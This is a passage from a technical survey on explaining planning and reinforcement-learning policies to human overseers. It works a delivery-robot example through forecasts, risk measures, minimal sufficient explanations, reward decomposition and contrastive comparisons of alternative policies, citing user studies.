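Without a fixed policy, the tool can only give the lowest and highest answers that any policy could produce. The chance of being blocked ranges from 0 for a robot that always goes round to 0.35 for one that always takes the hall. These limits describe the task, so an overseer who wants to know about this robot must check that the tool used the robot's policy.

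Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* that solving a single system of linear equations gives the expected number of visits to every state, and that the chance of each possible ending follows from these numbers. For the delivery robot, 45% of trips end with a clear run through the hall, 5% after a wait and 50% with the detour.

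These answers are exact for the model if the program solves the equations exactly. For large models, it usually relies on value iteration, and many tools stop when the values barely change. Mertens and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. If each wait worked only once in 1,000 tries, a blocked robot would need 1,000 waits on average, but a program that stopped when the estimate rose by less than 0.01 would still be about 10 short. Their method avoids this by calculating lower and upper limits on the answer and continuing until the two are close enough. It can handle models with millions of states.

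When a model is too large even for this, statistical model checking can simulate it many times and report an estimate with a margin of error. Rare events require many runs, because a small sample can miss them. For example, there is an 8% chance that the robot never gets blocked in 50 simulated deliveries.

Robots already use the exact methods. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software reruns such checks as the robots' maps change.

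### How a forecast corrects the examples

If the overseer has time for only one clip, HIGHLIGHTS will show them the robot stuck in the hall, which happens on 5% of trips. More clips don't necessarily help. Suppose the program picks five clips from 50 trips, with at most one clip per trip. On average, two or three of the 50 trips include a blockage, and the program picks those first. The remaining clips show quiet departures, because their gap of 2.2 is larger than the 1.8 for busy ones. None of the clips shows the detour, although the robot takes it on half of its trips. The overseer could easily conclude that the robot always uses the hall and gets stuck about half the time, even though every clip is genuine.

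HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably include a clip of the detour, but it would give a rare blockage as much space as an everyday departure. Random clips reflect what is typical, but five random trips have a 77% chance of including no blockage, so the overseer might never find out how the robot treats people in its way.

Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight. The forecast supplies those numbers:

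| Situation | What the robot does | Importance gap | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Waits | 3 | 5% |
| Depot, hall quiet | Takes the hall | 2.2 | 50% |
| Depot, hall busy | Goes round | 1.8 | 50% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a blocked robot has also left the depot on a quiet day.

### When an average isn't enough

No delivery takes 3.7 minutes. Half of all trips take 5 minutes, 45% take 2, 2.5% take 4, and 2.5% take 6 or more. In *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a similar example of a drone whose flights use 7.51 units of energy on average, although few use close to that amount. They propose checking requirements of the form Pr(X ≤ r) ≥ α, meaning that the total X stays within a limit r with at least probability α. The delivery robot would meet the requirement "at most 5 minutes on at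 least 95% of trips", because 97.5% of its trips take 5 minutes or less.

An average can also make a serious harm look like a minor nuisance. Suppose the robot pushed through people whenever it was blocked. It would cause an average of 0.5 points of disturbance per trip, because one trip in 20 would cause 10 points and the rest would cause none. If a harm is severe and good trips can't make up for it, the overseer needs to know its probability as well as the average. They should also know how often the system will run. About one delivery in 80 takes at least 8 minutes, so in a week with 100 deliveries there is a 72% chance of at least one such delay.

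If the size of the harm varies, its probability isn't enough either. Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, calculate the full distribution of outcomes and use two measures of the worst ones. The 99% value-at-risk is the smallest value that at least 99% of trips do not exceed, which is 8 minutes for the delivery robot. Conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst 1% of trips, which is 10.5 minutes. For models too large to solve exactly, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, show how to estimate both measures from simulations, with guaranteed limits on the error.

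A worst case is most useful when something must never happen. The delivery robot's chance of pushing through people is exactly 0, and it would still be 0 if the designer had misjudged how often people block the hall. The robot's longest possible trip is less useful, because any number of waits can fail in a row.

Figures for rare events also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The 10.5-minute figure is based on the assumption that each wait has a 50% chance of working, no matter how many earlier waits have failed. If half of all blockages cleared after one wait and the other half lasted an hour, the first wait would still work half the time, but one trip in 40 would take more than an hour.

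## Justifying an action by its expected rewards

A forecast shows where a policy leads, but not why the planner preferred it. In an MDP, the planner always chooses an action because it has the highest action value. But the two totals for the busy depot, −5 and −6.8, explain little by themselves, and the full calculation is usually too long to follow. Researchers have therefore looked for a part of the calculation that is short enough to read but still contains the reason for the choice.

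### Naming the most relevant state factor

Emergencies in a power plant are rare, so operators practise for them on a simulator. In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues describe an assistant that watches a trainee and gives advice when the trainee departs from an MDP's policy. In their exercise, the water level in a tank called the drum becomes unstable, and the trainee has to use valves to return it to a safe state. The model's four state factors are the pressure in the drum, the flow of steam, the flow of feed water and the power the plant is generating.

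At first, an expert wrote the explanations by hand. Each contained the recommended action, a short text on why it was right, and a diagram of the plant with one factor highlighted. In one, the trainee should close the feed-water valve mainly because the plant is generating no power, so the diagram highlights power generation. The expert had built every explanation around one such factor, and the researchers wrote a program to identify that factor automatically.

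The program changes one factor at a time, keeps the others fixed, and measures how far the value of the state can move:

relevance of X = largest V(s′) − smallest V(s′)

where s′ runs over the states that differ from the current one only in X, along with the current state itself. The factor with the largest spread becomes the explanation. If two factors tie, the program prefers the one whose changes would more often alter the best action. It then fills in a template with facts about the action, the factor and the equipment from a knowledge base. A novice gets general information about valves as well, while an advanced trainee gets a shorter text.

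In 10 test cases, the program chose the same factor as the expert every time, although some cases needed the tie-break. The group's *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008) tested the two measures separately on 30 states and reported strong general agreement with the expert. The measure based on value gave more specific answers than the one based on changes of action.

There is also some evidence that such explanations help people learn. Ten potential users, divided into two groups, practised with the assistant, but only one group saw explanations. That group later did significantly better in similar situations without the assistant. The expert had written those explanations, so the result doesn't show that the automatic ones work as well.

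The rule explains the delivery robot's action poorly. At the busy depot, changing the hall to quiet moves the value from −5 to −2.8, a spread of 2.2. Changing the location can move it anywhere from −8 (blocked) to 0 (delivered), a spread of 8. The program would therefore explain that the robot is going round because it is at the depot. Location has the greatest effect on how well the trip turns out, but it doesn't determine which of the two routes the robot takes.

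A designer could tell the program to ignore location, and it would then pick the busy hall. Someone would still have to explain why a busy hall is bad. In the power plant, the knowledge base supplied that explanation.

### The smallest proof that an action is best

Khan and colleagues wanted explanations that need no hand-written knowledge. Their first attempt, *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, filled in ready-made sentences, for instance that an action is the only one likely to lead to some desirable state. But such a sentence can be true of a bad action. For example, the robot shouldn't take the hall on a busy day, even though it is the only route that could get the parcel there in 2 minutes.

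A minimal sufficient explanation contains enough facts to prove that the action is best, and no smaller set of facts would prove it.

The facts come from the expected visits. Each fact is a term, the expected visits to a set of states multiplied by the reward those states bring, and all the terms together add up to the action's value. The program finds the smallest proof like this:

1. For each kind of reward, such as minutes or disturbance, list the values it can take and the states that bring each value.
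2. Calculate the expected visits to each of these sets if the system takes the chosen action and then follows its policy. Multiply by the reward to get the term.
3. Work out the term's worst case, which is the same number of visits multiplied by the lowest reward of that kind in the model.
4. Subtract the worst case from the term. The difference is the gain from including the term.
5. Sort the terms by gain and add them to the explanation, largest first, until it is sufficient.

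The program counts every omitted term at its worst case. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, write the value of an explanation E as

V(E) = Σ λᵢ rᵢ (terms in E) + Σ λⱼ r_min (terms left out)

where λ is the expected number of visits, r the reward and r_min the lowest reward of that kind. The program stops when V(E) is higher than the value of every other action. At that point, even the worst rewards for the omitted terms couldn't make another action better.

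*Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010) gives a small example in which a student gets 100 points for completing six courses and 100 for covering three subject areas. The best choice of courses gives a 67% chance of the first reward and a 95% chance of the second, so its expected value is 162 points. The next-best choice gives chances of 25% and 68%, so its expected value is 93. The 95% chance of covering the subject areas contributes 95 points, and everything else adds at least 0. Since 95 is more than 93, that term alone is enough to show that the best choice beats the next-best.

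A student comparing the two choices would most want to see the term for completing the courses, though, because it accounts for 42 of the best choice's 69-point lead. Covering the areas accounts for the other 27. The method searches for the shortest proof, which may not include the biggest difference.

The program puts each term into one of three sentence templates:

- If the action leads to these states far more often than any other action would (at least twice as often, in their program), or far less often, the sentence presents it as the only action that does so.
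- If it has the highest or lowest number of visits by a smaller margin, the sentence gives the number and adds that it is "as high" or "as low" as for any other action.
- In all other cases, the sentence gives only the number.

### The proof for the delivery robot

The robot's rewards are of two kinds. The lowest reward for minutes is −5, for going round, and the lowest for disturbance is −10, for pushing through. The terms for the two depot states are:

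| State and action | Term | Expected visits | Value | Worst case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, go round | Step with no disturbance | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Busy, go round | Step of 5 minutes | 1 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Quiet, hall | Step with no disturbance | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Quiet, hall | Steps of 2 minutes | 1.2 | −2.4 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Quiet, hall | Steps with 2 points of disturbance | 0.2 | −0.4 | −2 | 1.6 |

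At the busy depot, the explanation needs only one term, "no disturbance". With the minutes at their worst case, the explanation is worth 0 − 5 = −5, which is higher than the −6.8 for the hall.

At the quiet depot, the same term gives 0 − 6 − 2 = −8, which is lower than the −5 for going round. Adding the 2-minute steps raises the total to 0 − 2.4 − 2 = −4.4, so the proof needs both the term for no disturbance on the first step and the term for the expected minutes.

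For the busy depot, however, the overseer would learn from the sentence only that going round is likely to lead to a step with no disturbance about once, and that no other action does so more often. This is true because the trip through the hall also begins with one undisturbed step. The 2.4 points of disturbance come later, while the robot waits. The proof is valid, but the overseer doesn't learn what is wrong with the hall.

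The templates suit the course adviser better because its model gives rewards only at the end of the final term, so each number of visits is the chance of meeting a requirement. The numbers are harder to interpret when rewards build up step by step. For example, in a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, one explanation for giving no prompt was that this would lead to "no prompt" about 12.71 times.

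The worst cases can also make an explanation unnecessarily long. Suppose the designer adds a 20-minute route that the robot would never use. The lowest reward for minutes is now −20, and the explanation at the busy depot needs both terms instead of one, even though the policy and the two routes in question haven't changed.

### Length, speed and the students' reactions

In practice the proofs were short. Khan and colleagues generated explanations for 182 starting states of the course adviser. One term was enough in 134 of them and two in the other 48, out of a possible four. The handwashing system had 19 possible terms, and across 382 starting states it needed between two and six:

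| Terms in the explanation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwashing states | 142 | 94 | 119 | 2 | 25 |

Explanations tended to be longer when another action was nearly as good as the best one, so a long explanation hints at a close decision. For the course adviser, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best one when the explanation needed only one term, and 81% when it needed two.

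Once the policy had been computed, generating an explanation took about one second for course advice and four seconds for handwashing on an ordinary laptop of the time. The course adviser was faster despite having over 500 times as many states, because it had fewer kinds of reward and fewer reward values.

Khan and colleagues then showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each. The program had explained three of them, and the explanations for the other two were of the kind a human adviser would give. The program's explanations drew 111 responses:

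- In 59% of them, the student could understand the explanation without further information.
- In 76%, the student believed it was accurate.
- In 71%, the student said it had provided extra information that helped with the decision.
- In 69%, the student wanted more information than it contained.

Students disagreed with the recommendation 26 times at first, and in nine of those cases they changed their minds after seeing the explanation. This is some evidence that the explanations influenced them, but no group saw the recommendations without explanations, so a few students might have changed their minds anyway. The study also did not measure whether those who changed their minds made better choices.

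Most of the other disagreements were about factors the model left out. Students cared about their interests, career plans and how hard a course was, whereas the model rewarded only the completion of degree requirements. The university's advisers raised the same point. A better explanation could not have settled these disagreements, because a student who finds two courses boring can accept that they are the best way to finish a degree and still not want to take them.

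The explanation may still be useful in such a case, because it shows the student which goals the program took into account. A student who sees only degree requirements in the list knows that the program left out their career plans, and has a good reason to overrule it. An overseer who knows that workmen have closed the long corridor should likewise overrule the delivery robot, even if its proof is sound. An evaluation that counted only persuaded users as successes would wrongly count both cases as failures.

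Some of those who wanted more information asked for the numbers for other actions. Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another, particularly when they had a favourite, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for the student's preferred action. This wouldn't be enough for the delivery robot, because both routes have exactly one undisturbed step and the comparison would be 1 against 1.

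Most students also wanted to keep their human advisers. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% chose the adviser's and the program's together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone.

### Splitting the value into kinds of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the comparison. They divide the reward into components with recognisable meanings, so that

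R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the components. Each Q_c is the total of that one kind of reward that the system can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. To explain why it prefers one action to another, the program subtracts the components of the second from those of the first.

On a busy day, the trip through the hall takes 2 minutes plus an average of 1.2 waits of 2 minutes each, or 4.4 minutes. The waits cause an average of 2.4 points of disturbance. Going round takes 5 minutes and causes no disturbance. The detour therefore takes 0.6 minutes longer on average but avoids 2.4 points of disturbance, which gives the margin of 1.8.

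| State | Chosen action | Alternative | Difference in minutes | Difference in disturbance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, hall busy | Go round | Through the hall | −0.6 | +2.4 | 1.8 |
| Depot, hall quiet | Through the hall | Go round | +2.6 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Blocked | Wait | Push through | −3 | +6 | 3 |

Positive numbers favour the chosen action. An overseer can see from the first row that the robot takes the detour to avoid bothering people, even though the trip is slightly longer.

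This comparison can still get long when there are many components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 over its alternative, and disadvantages of 5.5 and 0.5, which total 6. The program adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 6, so it keeps 5 and 3 and leaves out 1. It then selects the fewest disadvantages that show why both advantages are necessary. The 5.5 is enough because it outweighs the 5 alone, so the program leaves out 0.5.

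Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a minimal sufficient explanation too, but it differs from the one Khan and colleagues defined. It compares the action with one alternative and shows the user the disadvantages, using their actual values instead of worst cases. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that the worst-case assumption makes the older explanations longer. At the quiet depot, for example, the saving of 2.6 minutes alone outweighs the 0.4 points of disturbance, while the older method needs two terms in favour of the hall.

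The components must all describe the same policy, but they may not when a system learns its values by trial and error. One earlier learning method, HRA, trains each component as if the system would pursue that kind of reward alone. For the blocked robot, the minutes component would be based on pushing through, with a penalty of 1, and the disturbance component on waiting, with a penalty of 4. The blocked state would then have a value of −5 instead of −8. This would give the busy hall a value of −2 + 0.6 × (−5) = −5, the same as going round, because the calculation combines the shorter time from pushing with the lower disturbance from waiting.

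Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule that picks the best overall action and then updates every component for that action. They prove that, when the program stores its values in a table, each component converges to the correct value for the best policy. A planner that already has the full model can calculate the components directly instead of learning them.

Their case studies show the kinds of problems a developer can find this way. In a simulated moon landing, the system based its decisions almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Another system favoured crashing early because this avoided further penalties for things such as fuel and speed. A third problem was a positive estimate for a kind of reward that could only be negative. The researchers traced it to the optimiser, the part of the software that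 adjusts the network during training.

A language model can also help a designer split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of a reward function and asks it to return each component separately, with a short name. The designer should check that the components still add up to the original reward, since otherwise the explanation would describe a different objective.

The split shows what kind of penalty an action brings but not when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) calculates the expected outcome separately for each future step. For the busy hall, the expected disturbance is 0 on the first step, 1.2 on the second and 0.6 on the third, and it halves with each step after that. The total is still 2.4 points, but the overseer can see that the disturbance starts after the robot has entered the hall.

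Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, trace a policy to particular sources of reward. For each starting state, their method finds which rewards the system will collect and whether it will collect them once or repeatedly. The method can't explain the delivery robot's policy, because it works only if every action has one possible outcome and all rewards are positive, and neither is true of the robot.

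### What people learn from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 students who had never taken a course in AI. The students watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. One group saw bars for six components of the expected score, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of the game that most affect the program's estimates. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither.

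At the end, the students described how the program made its decisions. Those who had seen reward bars gave better descriptions than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). In direct comparisons between groups, students who saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than those who saw neither.

The bars helped some students find a flaw in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, though it would never choose a friendly target if it could avoid one. It had learned these predictions while still making random moves, so they included the penalties from those moves. Only eight students noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

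The students also predicted the program's next move before each explanation, and the bars gave no clear advantage in this task. Results varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. In three decisions, the students who saw both explanations predicted worst and those who saw neither predicted best. Some of the students who saw both explanations tried to use everything they had seen and lost track of the main factor. The group that saw both also had 17 timeouts, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

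This suggests showing an overseer the bars when there is time to study them, and for decisions that look strange. The bars helped people who had to describe the program's reasoning, but there is little evidence here that they would help someone quickly predict the next action.

### Arguments that aim to convince

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish explaining a recommendation from arguing for it. In an explanation, they write, both sides already agree that something is true and discuss why. A student who doubts a course recommendation hasn't agreed yet, so the program has to argue for it. Dodson and colleagues therefore choose the facts most likely to convince the student, whereas Khan and colleagues choose facts that account for enough of the reward.

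Their adviser builds its argument from two sources, the first of which is the MDP. Since people care more about the near future than the planner does, the program looks only at how well the recommended course prepares the student for the next one. It calculates the value of every two-course sequence, assuming that the student follows the policy afterwards. For each possible second course, it counts how many alternatives to the recommended course would prepare the student better. It then gives the second courses with the lowest count as reasons, in sentences such as "this action will best prepare you for" software engineering.

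The other source is a set of 2,693 grades from 955 former students. In the paper's illustration, 65% of students who did well in introductory programming also did well in the recommended course, compared with 46% of everyone who took it. A student with a good grade in programming sees that they are more likely to do well, but not the percentages. When the program has to express a probability, it uses phrases such as "likely" for anything above 0.5 and "very likely" above 0.8.

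This is probably easier to read than a count of expected visits, but it is a weaker justification. A student who did well in programming might do well in most courses, so the grades don't show that this course is the best one to take now. The program also selects the most favourable statistics. That may be harmless when the recommendation is good, but an overseer who has to catch bad recommendations would see only the strongest evidence for each one.

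The evidence so far doesn't settle which approach works better. Dodson and colleagues had tried their system only informally, with computer science students, and were planning a larger study to compare convincing arguments with fuller ones. In *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues report surveys of over 500 students and conclude that advising software can support human advisers, especially in planning courses. This conclusion is more about the value of such a tool than about its explanations.

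The method also works only for a narrow range of tasks. Dodson and colleagues claim that it carries over to other tasks only when no reward is negative, and it needs actions that prepare for later ones. The delivery robot meets neither condition, because its rewards are all negative and its trip ends once it has gone round, with no next action to prepare for.

### Proof within the model, and numbers without units

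Like any why-explanation, these justifications take the model as given. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't show whether the model's probabilities and rewards are correct. They consider this acceptable because the mathematics of MDPs is well established, so an expert only needs to check the inputs to the calculation. An explanation helps the expert do this by identifying which parts of the model mattered.

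Explanations differ in how well they expose an error in the model. Suppose people actually block a busy hall 30% of the time, not the 60% the model assumes, so the hall is the better route. The one-term proof for the detour contains only the undisturbed step, so it gives the engineer nothing to check. The comparison by components includes the figure of 2.4 points, or 1.2 waits per trip, which anyone who has watched the hall could recognize as too high.

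The size of a reward is also hard to interpret, because rewards mostly express preferences. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave the policy the same but raise the margin from 1.8 to 18. The three sentence templates therefore give expected visits and never rewards. Khan and colleagues proved that their explanations don't change when a designer multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each one.

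Adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if they all take the same number of steps. The delivery robot's trips vary in length. If the designer added 3 to the reward for every step, the robot would choose the busy hall, because a trip with several waits would receive the bonus several times. Going round would be worth −2 and the hall −0.2.

Reward decomposition shows the reward numbers directly, so it depends more on the overseer knowing what they mean. An overseer can understand "0.6 minutes" as it is, but "2.4 points of disturbance" has to be translated back into events. It would be clearer to tell the overseer, "Going round takes about 36 seconds longer on average, but the hall would mean stopping among people and waiting about 1.2 times per trip."

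Even then, the comparison is reliable only for the current policy. The planner would give up the detour if a point were worth less than 0.4 minutes, but an overseer might calculate the threshold as 0.6 minutes ÷ 2.4 points = 0.25 minutes per point. The calculation is wrong because when a point is worth less than half a minute, a blocked robot should push through instead of waiting, which makes the hall faster and changes both of the numbers the overseer used.

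## Answering "why not that instead?" by comparing policies

An overseer who asks "Why not the hall?" names only a first action. The value of that action depends on what the robot would do if people blocked its way, so someone has to turn the foil into a complete policy.

### Completing the foil

On a busy day, the main options are:

| Policy | Average minutes | Average disturbance | Compared with going round | Total |
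|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 5 | 0 | | −5 |
| Hall, then wait if blocked | 4.4 | 2.4 | Saves 0.6 minutes, adds 2.4 points | −6.8 |
| Hall, then push through if blocked | 2.6 | 6 | Saves 2.4 minutes, adds 6 points | −8.6 |

Under the designer's weights, the detour scores better than either trip through the hall, but the two hall trips look very different to someone in a hurry. Going through the hall causes 4 points of disturbance for every minute it saves if the robot would wait, but only 2.5 if it would push through.

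The simplest way to complete a foil is to force one action and let the planner replan the rest. Under the designer's weights, a blocked robot should wait, so the overseer would see the saving of 0.6 minutes. Forcing a whole path also fixes the later actions, so the overseer can ask about pushing through. They can also impose a property on the policy and let the planner choose the actions. If they require an average of at most 4 minutes on busy days, the robot has to push through, because waiting takes too long.

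Some properties concern the order of events. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives the example of a robot that should wait until somebody moves an obstacle. The planner turns this requirement into a small automaton that tracks whether the robot has obeyed it so far, and adds the automaton's status to the state. The foil "wait once, then push through" would also need an automaton, because the delivery robot's state doesn't record earlier waits. This foil saves 1.5 minutes and adds 4.2 points. If no policy can follow the sequence of states a user asks for, Garlan proposes finding one that follows as much of it as possible.

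People often leave out the foil. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) notes that earlier research left open which contextual cues people use to work out the foil the questioner had in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, avoids guessing. Its valid foils are only the options the program could have taken at the same decision point, and it answers a question that has no stated foil by combining the explanations for all of them. The answer can become long, so it may be easier to ask a patient overseer, "Through the hall, and then what?"

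### Comparing consequences

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, build the foil from the system's own action values. In their example, a user asks why a program crossing a grid goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the actions in the question:

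Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

where Q_t contains the usual action values, Q_I the bonuses, and Q_f the values that determine the foil policy. The bonuses shrink with distance from the current state, so the foil follows the user's request at first and then drifts back to the usual policy.

At the busy depot, a bonus of more than 1.8 would send the delivery robot into the hall. The robot would wait if the bonus had faded by the time people blocked its way. It would push through only if the blocked state had a bonus of more than 3. But van der Waa and colleagues' formula for the bonus compares only the immediate rewards of the two actions. Pushing through has an immediate reward 7 lower than waiting, so the formula would make pushing even less attractive.

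The method then simulates both policies, translates the states into concepts such as "next to a trap", and lists the consequences that differ. One version follows only the most likely outcome of each action. On a quiet day, the most likely trip through the hall has no blockage, so this version would leave disturbance out of its comparison of the hall and the detour. Using a Markov chain of all possible outcomes avoids this omission.

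In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the more helpful one. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and contained plenty of information. The researchers suspect that the single actions in the examples were too obvious to need explaining. The researchers asked only what people preferred, so the survey doesn't show which explanations people understood better.

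A video can show the consequences of choosing a different action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) force a simulated car to take its second-best action, let it follow its usual policy for the next few steps, and show the result alongside what it would normally have done. They first chose situations with a large gap between action values, but the car usually steered straight back to its original course, so the two videos were almost identical. They then switched to situations where the two futures ended in states of clearly different value. They also suggest forcing several actions in a row.

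In the first study, 115 people judged which of two rewards mattered more to a car's policy. People who saw only the videos were right 42% of the time, people who saw only the reward components 45%, and people who saw both 64%. A second study, in which 49 people each tried all three formats, gave similar results. Although the videos had produced the lowest scores, 28 people ranked them first, and 26 ranked the combination last.

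### Trade-offs in familiar terms

The planner can also propose foils itself. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* addresses systems that balance several objectives, such as travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The total cost is a weighted sum of these objectives, and the explanation describes what the system would gain and lose by choosing differently.

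The designer first ties each cost to a concept that users know. There are three types:

- For events, such as collisions, the explanation gives the expected number.
- For ordinary measurements, such as time, it gives the amount.
- For a scale that the designer invented, such as intrusiveness, it gives the number of times each level occurs, because a sum of invented penalties has no clear meaning.

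Disturbance is an invented scale, so the delivery robot should report 1.2 waits or 0.6 pushes instead of points.

For each objective, the program then searches for a policy that improves it by a set amount while worsening the others as little as possible. It keeps only Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning policies that no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. To find them, it solves a linear program over expected visits, with an added limit on the objective to be improved. It also adds a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which prevents the policy from choosing at random between actions.

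A robot that randomly chose to push through the hall on a quarter of busy days and go round on the others would average 4.4 minutes and 1.5 points, which beats always taking the hall and waiting. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude randomized policies because they are harder to describe and because the system may carry out the task only once.

Changing the weights wouldn't be enough to find every alternative. No weight on disturbance makes "hall, then wait" the best policy on a busy day, because any weight low enough to send the robot into a busy hall is also low enough to make it push through. The limit on time does find that policy, because if the required saving is 0.1 minutes, the least disturbing way to achieve it is to take the hall and wait.

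If the required saving is 1 minute, however, the program finds "hall, then push through". The required saving therefore determines which alternative the user sees. A small one can produce an alternative almost identical to the plan, so Sukkerd and colleagues suggest setting a larger target and letting the program fall short of it at a penalty. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty.

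A template turns the result into sentences. With a target of 1 minute, the delivery robot might say, "I could save 2.4 minutes on average by taking the hall, but I would have to push past people on 60% of busy trips. The time saved is not worth the extra disturbance." The robot would add that disturbance is already as low as possible, since no policy causes less than the detour.

This still doesn't show which behaviour produces the trade-off. *TREX* (2026) makes this criticism of existing methods for systems that learn to balance several objectives. It links the trade-offs to recurring patterns in a policy's behaviour.

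### An experiment on judging the plan

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people notice that a robot's priorities differ from their own. They recruited 106 people online and analysed the answers of 99. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. They then saw three delivery plans and decided whether each was the best available. In half of the scenarios, the robot had used different priorities from the participant's and a better plan existed.

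Everyone saw the route on a map and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw between one and three alternatives, with their gains and losses. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high in that group (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. For a typical participant and question, the paper's statistical model gives these chances of a correct answer:

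| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan was the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better plan existed | 44% | 75% |

When people weren't shown alternatives, they did slightly worse than chance at recognising a plan that didn't suit them. They were about as confident about these plans as about plans that did suit them, and Garlan reports that they tended to agree with the robot. Seeing the alternatives raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

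This is strong evidence that alternatives help people check a plan, but the alternatives in this task were unusually easy to use because participants could multiply each quantity by its price and compare the totals. A building manager has no exact figure for how bad it is when a robot pushes past a visitor, so they may find the same comparison harder.

### Choosing which decisions to compare

Chen, Boggess and Feng, in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, use three measures to decide which decisions to explain and what reasons to give:

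- **Selectiveness** limits the explanation to critical states, where the gap between the best and worst actions is larger than a chosen threshold.
- **Constrictiveness** measures how far an action narrows the robot's later options. The fewer actions it leaves open at later critical states, the more constrictive it is.
- **Responsibility** measures how much worse an action makes the result than the best alternative would. (Work on causation uses the same word for something else.)

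In their example, a robot crosses a grid in which each move works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. At square 10, the expected remaining distance is 6.666 moves. It is 5.555 from the square to the east and 9.999 from the square to the south. The scores are

east: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 5.67

south: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 9.67

The gap of 4 exceeds the threshold of 0, so this state is critical. Moving south has a responsibility of 4 for the longer distance, and moving east has 0. Moving east also leaves four options at later critical states, compared with two for moving south. The program can therefore justify moving east as the shortest route, the most flexible route, or both.

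These scores leave out the cost of the move. This doesn't matter in a grid where every move costs the same, but at the quiet depot the detour would score 0 and the hall 0.8, so the worse route would look better. Action values would correct this. Flexibility can also be a poor reason for choosing a route. A busy hall leaves the robot two later options and the detour leaves none, but those two options are to wait in a crowd or push through it.

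In the study, 100people saw three routes, each with seven kinds of explanation, and rated how well they understood each explanation and how far they trusted it to be correct. Giving a reason for a move raised ratings of understanding. Responsibility also raised trust, while constrictiveness had little effect on it. Selectiveness lowered both ratings. When asked to choose, 58% of people preferred a list of every move and 26% preferred a list of only the critical ones. Explanations that combined all three measures took less time to read than the full list but didn't improve understanding as much as expected.

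People may accept shorter explanations when the alternative is hundreds of moves rather than a route on a 10-by-10 grid. The study also measured only what people said they understood. All the routes were good, so the study can't show whether the reasons would help an overseer catch a bad one.

### Wishes that exclude each other

An overseer may have several wishes instead of one foil. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) shows which wishes cannot be combined in a stochastic shortest path problem. The user states each wish as a property of the policy, either a minimum probability of achieving something or a maximum expected cost. The program then looks for minimal conflicts, sets of properties that no policy can satisfy together but that some policy could satisfy if the user loosened or dropped any one of them.

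Suppose the overseer considers four limits for a busy day: an average of at most 3 minutes, at most 4.5 minutes, at most 3 points of disturbance, and at most 1 point. There are two minimal conflicts:

- at most 3 minutes with at most 3 points
- at most 4.5 minutes with at most 1 point

The program wouldn't list "at most 3 minutes with at most 1 point", because loosening either limit to the other value on the list still leaves an impossible pair.

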